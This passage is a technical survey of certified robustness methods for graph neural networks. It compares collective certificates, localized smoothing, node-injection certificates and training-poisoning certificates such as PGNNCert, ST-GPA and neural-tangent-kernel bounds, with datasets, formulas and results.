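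Li and Wang also compared joint certificates on Proteins. Both versions of AGNNCert certified up to 15 edits and GNNCert up to seven, but the edge-centric version of AGNNCert counts a rewritten node once for each of its links. Proteins nodes average almost four links, so 15 edits cover about four rewritten nodes, and only if the method removes isolated nodes. GNNCert's seven edits can all be rewritten nodes, however many links they have. The node-centric version's figure is directly comparable with GNNCert's because both count each edge or rewritten node once. GNNCert's result would be somewhat better for some mixed attacks if the calculation counted the crossings in the grid only once.

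### Larger graphs and changing identifiers

Li and Wang also tested Amazon2M, a graph of 2.4 million products with 62 million links between those that customers often buy together. With 80 parts, accuracy was 68%, compared with 72% for the undefended graph neural network. Testing took 107 seconds instead of 1.1. The node-centric version certified some predictions against up to 50 edited edges and nodes, a guarantee that requires at least 100 parts.

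This graph is a better test of whether division can preserve useful structure, because the average product has about 50 links. If these links are split randomly into 80 parts, the product is still isolated in about 42 of them on average. Products with more links can have neighbours in most parts, so their neighbours can affect the outcome.

Big-Vul contains 10,900 C and C++ functions with a known vulnerability and 7,203 without. Each function becomes a graph whose nodes are statements and whose edges show how control and data flow between them. The edge-centric version reached 69% accuracy, one point below the ordinary GCN, although labelling every function "vulnerable" would score 60%. It certified some predictions against up to 24 edge edits, about a fifth of the edges in an average function.

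All these guarantees assume that the existing nodes keep their identifiers. A social network can use account numbers, which an attacker can't easily change. Molecules and programs often have no permanent labels, so their identifiers may just reflect the order of the nodes in a file. Renumbering the nodes leaves the graph unchanged but sends its edges to different groups, which can change every part. Smoothing that treats all nodes alike doesn't have this problem.

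Xia and colleagues tested only a mild version of this. When they joined each edge's two identifiers in reverse order, certified accuracy on MUTAG stayed at 92% for one edge edit. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on a lucky division. However, the method doesn't protect a prediction if the identifiers change after certification.

Li and Wang acknowledge the problem for tools that compare two programs, where an attacker can renumber many nodes without changing what the code does. It could also affect Big-Vul if the identifiers follow the order of the statements, because inserting one harmless line near the top of a function would then renumber everything below it. The certificate would count one new node and its edges, but most of the function's edges may have moved to other parts.

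## Certifying many nodes against one edited graph

All the node certificates described so far cover one prediction at a time. A defender may also want to know how many predictions across the graph an attacker could change. Certifying each node separately and counting the certificates gives a valid lower bound on the number of predictions that cannot change. This bound is often very pessimistic because it allows a different edited graph for each node, whereas all nodes actually share one graph and one budget. An edit near one node may have no effect on another, and some attacks are incompatible, for instance if one prediction changes only when a certain edge is added and another only when that edge is absent.

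A collective certificate gives a lower bound on the number of predictions that survive any single edited graph. For a set T of target nodes, the two counts are related by

$$
\min_{(A',F')\in B}\ \sum_{v\in T}\mathbf 1\big[f_v(A',F')=f_v(A,F)\big]\ \ \ge\ \ \sum_{v\in T}\ \min_{(A',F')\in B}\mathbf 1\big[f_v(A',F')=f_v(A,F)\big],
$$

where the symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On the left, the attacker chooses one graph for all nodes. On the right, each node has its own minimum, and so its own worst graph.

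### Two nodes and one edge

Suppose nodes u and v have receptive fields that do not overlap. Each node has a base certificate, which covers that node alone and fails if the attacker can delete one edge in its receptive field. With a budget of one deletion, the separate certificates guarantee neither prediction. But the deleted edge lies in at most one of the two fields, so at least one prediction stays the same, though which one depends on the edge the attacker chooses.

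Now suppose the attacker can also edit one attribute, and that no single attribute edit can break u. The answer then depends on v.

| Smallest attacks that v's base certificate doesn't cover | Survivors with a budget of one edge | Survivors with one edge and one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One edge deletion | 1 | 1 |
| One edge deletion, or one attribute edit | 1 | 0 |
| One edge deletion together with one attribute edit | 1 | 1 |

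In the middle row, the attacker can delete an edge near u and edit an attribute near v, so the certificate guarantees nothing. In the last row, breaking v takes both edits, which leaves none for u.

### Sharing out the budget

*Collective Robustness Certificates*, by Schuchardt and colleagues, turns this reasoning into an optimisation problem. For each target v, the problem requires the set P_v of smallest budgets that the base certificate does not cover. An algorithm finds these budgets by starting from zero edits and raising one radius at a time until the certificate fails.

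The certificate for v only has to cover edits inside the receptive field R_v. Undoing the edits outside R_v leaves the prediction for v unchanged, because it doesn't depend on them. So if the base certificate covers the remaining edits, the prediction on the fully edited graph must equal the original one. For a GCN, R_v has to include the edges attached to its outermost nodes, because deleting one changes the link counts that the network uses.

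Let x_w and y_w be the numbers of attribute bits the attacker adds and deletes at node w, and let z_e be 1 if the attacker deletes edge e. Without edge additions, the program is equivalent to

$$
\begin{aligned}
M=\max\ & \sum_{v\in T}t_v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t_v\le \sum_{\rho\in P_v}s_{v,\rho},\\
& \rho_a^F s_{v,\rho}\le\sum_{w\in R_v}x_w,\qquad \rho_d^F s_{v,\rho}\le\sum_{w\in R_v}y_w,\qquad \rho_d^A s_{v,\rho}\le\sum_{e\in R_v}z_e,\\
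& \sum_w x_w\le r_a^F,\qquad \sum_w y_w\le r_d^F,\qquad \sum_e z_e\le r_d^A,\\
& t_v,\ s_{v,\rho},\ z_e\in\{0,1\},\qquad x_w,\ y_w\in\{0,1,2,\dots\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The variable t_v can be 1 only if the edits inside R_v reach some budget ρ in P_v in every coordinate, at which point the base certificate no longer covers v. M is the largest number of predictions that one allocation of edits can leave uncovered, so at least |T| − M predictions do not change.

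The defender can add further limits on the attacker as linear constraints, even if the base certificates ignore them. For example, a binary variable for each node can indicate whether the attacker controls it, and the program then allows edits only at controlled nodes. When the base certificates use smoothing, Schuchardt and colleagues divide the 1% error probability by the number of nodes.

They also proved that with the 2020 smoothing certificate as the base, no method can guarantee a higher count from the vote shares and receptive fields alone. This result holds only if the program limits the changes at each node to the number of entries available there, so that it cannot, for instance, delete more words from a paper than the paper contains.

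### Why fractions keep the proof valid

Solving the integer program exactly is slow. On Cora, the time per certificate rose from under a second to 64 hours as the budget for edge deletions grew, and to 94 hours for attribute deletions. In practice, Schuchardt and colleagues let every variable take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program. The attacker can now half-delete an edge or partly break a prediction. Every real attack is still available, so this change can only raise the maximum M and lower the guaranteed count. For the small budgets where they could solve both programs, it lowered the certified ratio by about 4% at most.

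The loss can be much larger. Suppose 100 nodes have the same hub in their receptive fields, and each has a base certificate for up to four attribute edits but not five. With a budget of four, the separate certificates guarantee all 100 predictions. The linear program puts all four edits at the hub, counts every node as four-fifths broken and guarantees only 20. The defender can prevent this by fixing t_v at 0 for every node whose base certificate covers the full budget, since no real attack can break those nodes.

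### When the attacker can add edges

In the program, v's receptive field must contain everything that could affect v in any graph the attacker is allowed to produce. An attacker who can add edges can link v to any other node, so any node's attributes might affect v. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore treat every receptive field as the whole graph. Every edit then counts against every target, so the program certifies no more nodes than separate certificates do.

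For smoothed classifiers, the noise must not add edges, because a random edge could carry a message from a distant node. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore set p+, the probability that the noise adds an edge, to zero. As a result, their improved joint guarantee covers added and deleted attributes and deleted edges, but not added edges.

### Results with joint budgets

For the joint experiment, Schuchardt and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers per class and certified the papers not used for training or validation. The attacker could delete both words and edges. The noise deleted 60% of the words and 40% of the edges, and each base certificate used a million noisy copies. Separate certificates covered at least half of the papers for up to six deleted words, and the collective certificate did so for up to 39. Both limits assume no deleted edges, because a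 larger edge budget can only reduce the number of papers covered. The collective certificate also covered many more papers when the budgets allowed both word and edge deletions. Each calculation took about 107 seconds.

In a second experiment, the attacker could add and delete words but not edit edges. At some budgets, the collective certificate covered between 30% and 60% of papers, while separate certificates covered none.

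The gains look largest when the attacker can make only one kind of edit. The table gives the average certified budget, which weights each budget by the share of nodes certified at it.

| Graph and edits | Base certificate | Separate | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, words deleted | 2020 smoothing | 7.2 | 351.7 |
| Reuters news articles, words deleted | 2020 smoothing | 6.5 | 265.6 |
| WebKB web pages, words deleted | 2020 smoothing | 8.1 | 309.3 |
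| Citeseer, up to 21 words added per paper | Zügner and Günnemann's relaxation | 17.1 | 971.4 |

The average budget of 352 deletions is shared across all 2,110 papers in Citeseer, which amounts to one deleted word for every six papers. The collective certificate guarantees that many predictions survive an attack of this size, but it does not strengthen the protection for any particular paper.

Better base certificates also increased the number of nodes certified collectively. With a budget of 21 deleted words on Cora-ML, the certificate covered 76.9% of papers for the GCN and 88.3% for a network that limits the influence of unusual neighbours. With a budget of 1,000 edge deletions, about an eighth of all edges in Cora-ML, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio.

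### Less noise nearby and more far away

Some networks, such as APPNP, don't have small receptive fields. Every node can in principle influence every other, although most of the influence comes from nearby. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* uses this weaker form of locality. It divides the graph into clusters and, for the targets in each cluster, adds light noise to the clusters that matter most to them and heavy noise elsewhere. The targets keep most of the information they need, and edits in distant clusters have little effect on them.

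The method averages the base classifier's class probabilities instead of counting votes. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the predicted class's probability over noisy copies of the clean graph. If π(z) and π'(z) are the probabilities of obtaining the noisy copy z from the clean and the edited graph, the prediction is safe when

$$
\sum_z\frac{\pi'(z)^2}{\pi(z)}<1+\frac{(\mu-\frac12)^2}{\sigma^2}.
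$$

The sum equals 1 if the two graphs are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Because the noise changes each entry independently, the sum equals a product with one factor per edited entry. Taking logarithms gives each edit a weight, and the prediction is safe as long as the total weight stays below a limit. These weights replace the receptive fields in the linear program.

For example, if μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.2, the limit is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. With p+ = 0.01, the weights are as follows.

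| Edit | Weight nearby (p- = 0.6) | Most edits covered | Weight far away (p- = 0.95) | Most edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word deleted | 0.49 | 3 | 0.033 | 48 |
| Word added | 2.80 | 0 | 0.150 | 10 |

An attacker who concentrates the edits near one target therefore does little harm to targets in other clusters.

The experiments on APPNP divided Citeseer into five clusters and gave both methods 500,000 noisy copies in total. For deleted words, localized noise reached up to three times the average certified radius of uniform noise, and its most accurate model was about seven percentage points more accurate than the best model with uniform noise. On Cora-ML, one setting increased the radius by at least 50% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and another increased it by 20% but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. These experiments covered only attribute edits, so they did not test how well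 the method handles a joint budget.

### Injected nodes

An attacker who injects nodes also adds edges, which enlarges the receptive fields. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* accounts for this by treating the new edges as variables in the program. It uses the same threat model and noise as bi-smoothing, deleting edges with probability p_e and nodes with probability p_n.

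As in message interception, what matters is whether any route from an injected node to the target survives. The noise breaks a route of one edge with probability q₁ and a route of two edges with probability q₂, where

$$
q_1=1-(1-p_e)(1-p_n),\qquad q_2=1-\big[(1-p_e)(1-p_n)\big]^2.
$$

If the attacker creates m₁ one-edge routes and m₂ two-edge routes to target v, at least one of them survives with probability at most 1 − q₁^m₁ q₂^m₂. The prediction can change only if this bound reaches half the lead c_v of the top class over the runner-up. In logarithms, the condition for a possible change is

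$$
m_1\ln\frac1{q_1}+m_2\ln\frac1{q_2}\ \ge\ \ln\frac{1}{1-c_v/2}.
$$

This is linear in the numbers of routes, but a two-edge route can pass through a second injected node. Both edges are then unknown, so the program has to multiply two variables. The paper replaces each product with a new variable and lets variables take fractional values, which again can only lower the guaranteed count. A more compact version records only how many links each injected node has to other injected nodes. With 160 injected nodes, this cut the solving time from about 1,000 seconds to less than 90.

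The table gives the share of 100 correctly classified target nodes that each method certified, averaged over five random selections. Each injected node could have six edges on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer.

| Graph and noise | Edges the noise keeps | Certificates | 20 injected | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, p_e = 0.9, p_n = 0.9 | 0.1% | Separate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
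| | | Collective | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Cora-ML, p_e = 0.7, p_n = 0.9 | 0.3% | Separate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | Collective | 92.6% | 83.6% | 68.6% | 56.4% |
| Citeseer, p_e = 0.8, p_n = 0.7 | 1.8% | Separate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | Collective | 89.4% | 75.6% | 53.4% | 36.0% |

The separate certificates collapse suddenly because the bi-smoothing formula allows at most a fixed number of injected nodes, however one-sided the votes are. In the first setting, that limit is 118.

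A rough calculation explains the collective results in the same setting. Breaking a target whose vote is unanimous takes about 69 direct links. An attacker with 140 nodes has 840 edges, enough to break 12 such targets and leave 88 of the 100 certified, compared with the 86.2% that the program guarantees. As with separate bi-smoothing certificates, the guarantee is strong mainly because the noise removes almost every edge, real or injected. In the last setting, where the noise keeps more of the graph, the certified share falls much faster.

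The program counts routes of at most two edges, which is enough for a two-layer GAT. A GCN that scales messages by node degree needs routes one edge longer, as in message interception. The published program omits these routes, so its proof does not cover such a GCN.

### One set of poisoned data

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to training data, where an attacker flips labels before a very wide network is trained. In a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, separate certificates covered no predictions when the attacker could flip four labels. The exact collective certificate covered over 40% of the 50 test papers for all the graph networks compared.

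This gain may arise because the attacker has to choose one set of training labels for the whole test set, and labels that push one paper towards the wrong class may push another towards the right one. Receptive fields can't explain the gain, because any training label can influence any prediction. The linear program of Schuchardt and colleagues would not capture these conflicting effects, since it uses the number of edits but not which class they favour.

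Two later papers use shared budgets outside graphs. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies many test examples against one poisoned set of labelled examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) does the same for ensembles whose members train on disjoint parts of the data and vote. A similar program could work for the divided graphs in the previous section, because an edge edit changes the same part for every target.

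### Where the gain disappears

In dense graphs, receptive fields overlap, so one edit can affect the predictions for many nodes. If every node has six links, the receptive field of a two-layer network contains at most 37 nodes. With 50 links per node, it can contain 2,501. Among the datasets Schuchardt and colleagues tested, separate certificates covered the largest share of nodes on Cora, while collective certificates covered the largest share on PubMed. They attribute this to graph structure. PubMed has slightly fewer links per node than Cora and seven times as many nodes, so the same budget reaches a smaller share of them.

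Density can also make individual predictions more robust. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that denser links in artificial graphs improved the collective guarantee against a few flipped labels, but not against many.

The gain disappears in deep networks because each layer extends the receptive field by one edge. A six-layer GCN's receptive field covers most or all of Citeseer, which leaves the original program almost nothing to exploit. Localized noise still increased the average certified radius for deleted words by at least 50% at some settings, but uniform noise sometimes did better for added words. Added words have high weights under localized smoothing's base certificate, as in the example above, and a deep GCN may depend more on distant nodes than APPNP does.

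Localized noise also needs separate noisy copies for each cluster. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* compares localized with uniform noise on photographs, using 15 regions. Uniform noise mostly did better when both methods processed the same total number of copies.

At small budgets, separate certificates may already cover every node, and the linear program can even do worse than they do, as with 20 injected nodes on Cora-ML. At very large budgets, the attacker can break nearly every target unless there are limits on how many nodes it controls and how many edits it makes at each one. When Schuchardt and colleagues set both limits for edge deletions on Cora-ML, the certified ratio stopped falling beyond a certain global budget, because the limits kept the attacker from using the rest.

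## Certifying against edits to the training graph

Most of the certificates so far keep the network's weights fixed, so they do not cover poisoning. Let θ(A, F, y) be the weights that training produces from the edges, the attributes and the known labels y. A poisoning certificate for node v has to compare two different networks:

$$
f_{\theta(A',F',y')}(A',F')_v=f_{\theta(A,F,y)}(A,F)_v\quad\text{for every permitted }(A',F',y').
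$$

An attacker who edits the training graph can flip labels as well as change edges and node attributes. Label flips have no counterpart at test time. If a model was trained on a poisoned graph, a test-time certificate covers only further edits, not the ones that poisoned the training.

When the training graph includes the test nodes, an edit to the graph affects both training and prediction. A false link between a labelled paper and a test paper affects what the network learns, and the network later passes messages along that link when it classifies the test paper. A proof that assumes a clean graph at prediction covers only the effect on training.

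Smoothing can certify against poisoned edges and attributes together if the defender treats training and prediction as one function, as Lai and colleagues did for injected nodes. The 2020 bound holds for any function of A and F, so in principle it applies to this one. But each vote then requires training a new network. With the noise used in the 2020 joint experiment, 1,000 unanimous networks would be barely enough to certify five deleted edges, and certifying a single added edge would take about 276,000.

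### One classifier for each part

PGNNCert, the method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, needs far fewer networks. It uses the edge-centric and node-centric divisions of AGNNCert, but applies them to the training data. The defender splits every training graph into S parts, collects part i of each graph into training set i, and trains one classifier per set. At prediction, classifier i votes on part i of the test graph. If training is deterministic, with fixed random seeds, a classifier whose training set is unchanged gets the same weights.

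The theorems bound how many classifiers can change when the attacker adds or deletes e edges and also injects, removes or rewrites n nodes with d links in total.

| Division | Node classification | Graph classification |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-centric | e + d | e + d |
| Node-centric | 2e + n | e + n |

The certificate holds if this number is at most M_max, the largest number of votes that can change without changing the winner. The factor of 2 is new, and it is needed because an edge's two directions usually go into different parts. Both parts contain labelled nodes during training, so both classifiers can change.

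The PGNNCert paper tests node classification on four graphs, using 50 parts, and graph classification on four datasets, using 60 parts. It reports certified sizes of up to 25 and 30 respectively, which are half the number of parts and the limit even when the vote is unanimous. The table gives certified accuracy against edge edits for two of the graph classification datasets.

| Dataset and method | No edits | 5 edges | 10 | 15 |
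|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Proteins, edge-centric | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Proteins, node-centric | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD, bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD, edge-centric | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD, node-centric | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

PGNNCert clearly beats bagging here, but at five edits none of the methods does better than a model that always predicts the larger class. Such a model would be right about 59% of the time on both datasets, and no edge edit could change its predictions.

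### What the proof assumes about the test graph

The proof compares the old and new weights on the same test subgraphs, so it assumes that the attacker does not edit the test graph. This is reasonable when classifying whole graphs, such as molecules, because the test graph is separate from the training graphs. If the attacker edits the test graph too, the defender can add the parts affected by those edits to the count.

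In node classification, the training graph and the test graph are usually the same. The bound still holds for edge edits, because an edge in part i can affect only the training and the vote of classifier i. It fails for some attribute edits, because every part contains every node with its attributes, and a labelled node contributes to the training loss even in parts where it has no edges. Changing a labelled node's attributes can therefore affect every classifier. The threat model allows such changes, although it forbids injecting or deleting labelled nodes.

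If an attacker inserts a rare word into the profile of an account labelled "spam", all 50 classifiers can learn to associate the word with spam, but the node-centric theorem allows for only one changed classifier. Rewriting the target's own profile can also change every vote, as it can with AGNNCert.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the attribute certificate applies only to graph classification, since every node is in every part. This is slightly too restrictive, because the argument still works in node classification for attribute edits at nodes that are neither labelled nor the target.

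### Too few labels and edges to divide

Gosch, Chen and colleagues object to simple division mainly because most graph datasets are too sparse for it. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1,000 parts still get 50 images each, and the vote reaches 50% certified accuracy against 392 flipped labels. Their split of Cora-ML has only 843 labelled papers, so 80 parts get about ten labels each for seven classes. The accuracy of a GCN ensemble drops to about 40% with 80 parts and just over 20% with 100, compared with 79% for a GCN trained on the undivided data.

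Splitting the graph into more parts also leaves fewer edges in each. With 50 parts, each part of Cora-ML has about 160 edges, or 0.11 links per paper. Beyond that point the parts are almost unconnected, and a graph neural network can do little more than a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each paper from its own words. The MLP is 74% accurate on Cora-ML and edge edits cannot affect it, so a structure certificate is useful only where its certified accuracy exceeds 74%. Simple division falls below that level at about 30 parts, which can certify at most 15 edits.

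PGNNCert's results only appear to contradict this. With 50 parts, its accuracy on Cora-ML was 68%, only five points below that of an undivided GCN, but PGNNCert doesn't divide the labels. Each classifier trains on all the labels and all the words, and loses only edges. As with AGNNCert, most votes on a typical paper come from classifiers that see only that paper's own words, so the small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the divided graph still helps.

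Gosch, Chen and colleagues tested this by running the node-centric version of PGNNCert on its original data splits, with 60 parts. Its certified accuracy against edge edits was below the MLP's accuracy on every dataset they compared. The same weakness makes an attack test in the PGNNCert paper hard to interpret. In that test, Metattack changed 40 edges and nodes in Cora-ML and lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%, but a classifier that barely uses edges would resist most of this attack anyway.

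Amazon-C, a graph of products, may be an exception. According to the PGNNCert supplement, its nodes have 71.5 links on average, so each node keeps about 1.4 links in each of 50 parts. Accuracy on Amazon-C was 81% with or without edge-centric division.

### Pseudo-labels and synthetic edges

Gosch, Chen and colleagues propose filling each part with guesses made from that part alone, a method they call self-training graph partition aggregation (ST-GPA).

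To protect against flipped labels, the defender divides the labels and keeps all edges and attributes in every part. Label propagation then spreads the few labels in a part along the edges:

$$
S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\,\tilde A\,S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y .
$$

Here S holds a score for each node and class, Y marks the known labels, and Ã is the adjacency matrix scaled by node degree. With α = 0.9, a node's scores come mostly from its neighbours. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class receive pseudo-labels. A graph neural network trains on these and adds its 50 most confident predictions per class, and the final classifier trains on the enlarged set. Propagation comes first because a network learns little from ten labels. A false label can spread widely within its own part but cannot reach another, so it still changes at most one vote.

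To protect against edge edits, the defender divides the edges instead. In each part, a network trains on the remaining edges and then adds synthetic edges between pairs of nodes that it confidently assigns to the same class. A second network trains on both the real and synthetic edges.

To handle label flips and edge edits at once, part i receives one group of labels and one group of edges, and the defender alternates between guessing edges and guessing labels. Each flipped label or edited edge changes one part, so the prediction is safe if the total number of flips and edits is at most M_max.

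| Attack | Parts | Most edits a unanimous vote can certify | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 80 | 40 | about 80% |
| Edited edges | 800 | 400 | about 76% |
| Both | 200 | 100 | about 67% |

As the budget grew, certified accuracy also fell much more slowly than with simple division. The joint certificate works only on larger graphs such as PubMed, which has 5,915 training labels. On the smaller citation graphs, the defender can use only about ten parts, and almost no certified accuracy remains against even a single edit.

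The structure results should be compared with the same self-training procedure run without any real edges, which is a stricter baseline than the MLP. If this baseline also reached 76%, it would be just as accurate and completely immune to edge edits. With 800 parts, a part of Cora-ML has about ten real edges, while the method usually adds more synthetic edges than the whole original graph had. The network that chooses them has almost no real edges to learn from, so its choices depend mainly on words and labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues stress that the number of parts has no theoretical limit, but with 16,000 parts, more than half would contain no real edge, and edge edits could hardly affect the result. There is some evidence that real edges still help. On artificial graphs with 100 parts, the structure certificate was useful only when at least 60% of the edges linked nodes of the same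 class.

ST-GPA also differs from PGNNCert in how it assigns edges and labels to parts. It hashes the attributes of an edge's two nodes, or of the labelled node, instead of their identifiers. Renumbering the nodes therefore doesn't change the division, as it could with earlier methods. However, the attributes must be trustworthy, because changing one word in a paper would change its hash, which could move its label and all its links to other parts. Every classifier also trains on all the attributes, so a different hash function alone would not protect against attribute changes. ST-GPA's joint certificate covers structure and labels, while PGNNCert's wider claim covers structure and attributes but not labels.

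Training takes about 6.4 seconds per label part on Cora-ML, or under nine minutes for 80 parts. The label certificate also runs on the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph, but adding synthetic edges takes too much computation at that size. Nobody knows how close the guarantees come to the true robustness. A structural attack designed for a single GCN did little damage to the 800-part ensemble, and nobody has yet built an attack that targets the division into parts.

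### Training as a kernel problem

Another approach analyses training directly. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, rely on a mathematical result about very wide networks. As the hidden layers grow without limit, training with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, which compares the target t with each of the m labelled nodes:

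$$
p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C .
$$

The labels y_i are +1 or −1, and the sign of p_t gives the predicted class. The neural tangent kernel Q_ti, which depends on the architecture, the edges and the attributes, measures how strongly a training step on node i moves the output for node t. Training sets only the weights α_i, and the optimal weights satisfy known conditions. The certificate encodes these conditions in a mixed-integer program and searches for the edits that push p_t furthest towards the other class.

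Suppose a target has a kernel value of 0.6 with a positive node and 0.4 with a negative one, and both weights are always 1. Then p_t = 0.2. Flipping the positive label changes p_t to −1, so the prediction isn't robust to one flipped label. Now suppose the labels can't change, but attribute edits can shift each kernel value by up to 0.1. If every possible edit shifts both values equally, p_t stays at 0.2. A method that bounds each value separately must still allow for both values being 0.5, which makes p_t = 0, so it can't certify the prediction.

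The certificate for attributes by Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues is incomplete because it gives each kernel value its own interval, which allows some combinations of values that could never occur. The attacker may shift the attributes of any untrusted node by a bounded distance, and the defender must know which nodes are trustworthy. The bounds include the effect of these edits at prediction time, and a separate version lets the attacker edit the target node as well. The method applies to GCN, APPNP, GraphSAGE and several other architectures. It does not cover edge edits, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

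The experiments used 384 continuous attributes per paper, computed by a language model. When the attacker could shift every labelled paper in a two-class version of Cora-ML, all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an MLP. Compared with a gradient attack, the bounds were tight for small shifts but loose for larger ones. With 20 labels, certifying a node took up to a minute. With seven classes and 140 labels, it could take ten hours.

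For flipped labels, Sabanayagam and colleagues obtain an exact answer, because the kernel stays fixed and each label has only two possible values. Training on few labels can be very fragile. On the six-class version of Citeseer, with 120 labels, one flip reduced the certified accuracy of a GCN from 66% to 10.7%, and two flips reduced it to zero. Because the method is exact, each prediction that lost its certificate can be changed by permitted flips in the infinitely wide network.

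The collective certificate showed an unexplained plateau. On two-class Cora-ML with 20 labels, it guaranteed 46.8% of a GCN's predictions against three flips, 43.6% against either four or five, and 8.4% against ten. Each calculation took 4.2 hours on average and occasionally three days.

Both kernel certificates are deterministic only for infinitely wide networks. A finite network behaves similarly with high probability, but nobody has worked out the constants needed to bound the difference for a particular network. Gosch, Chen and colleagues put the practical limit of the label certificate at 100 to 200 training labels. They also cite a 2026 extension to image datasets, which sacrifices some accuracy and still assumes infinite width.

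On two-class Cora-ML, the exact method and ST-GPA gave similar results. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 68.7% for the exact method and 66.5% for ST-GPA, whose result varied widely between runs. With 10% flipped, it was 32.6% for the exact method and 36.2% for ST-GPA. An inexact certificate can score higher than an exact one here because the two methods certify different classifiers, and ST-GPA's ensemble may be more robust than the single wide network that the exact method certifies.
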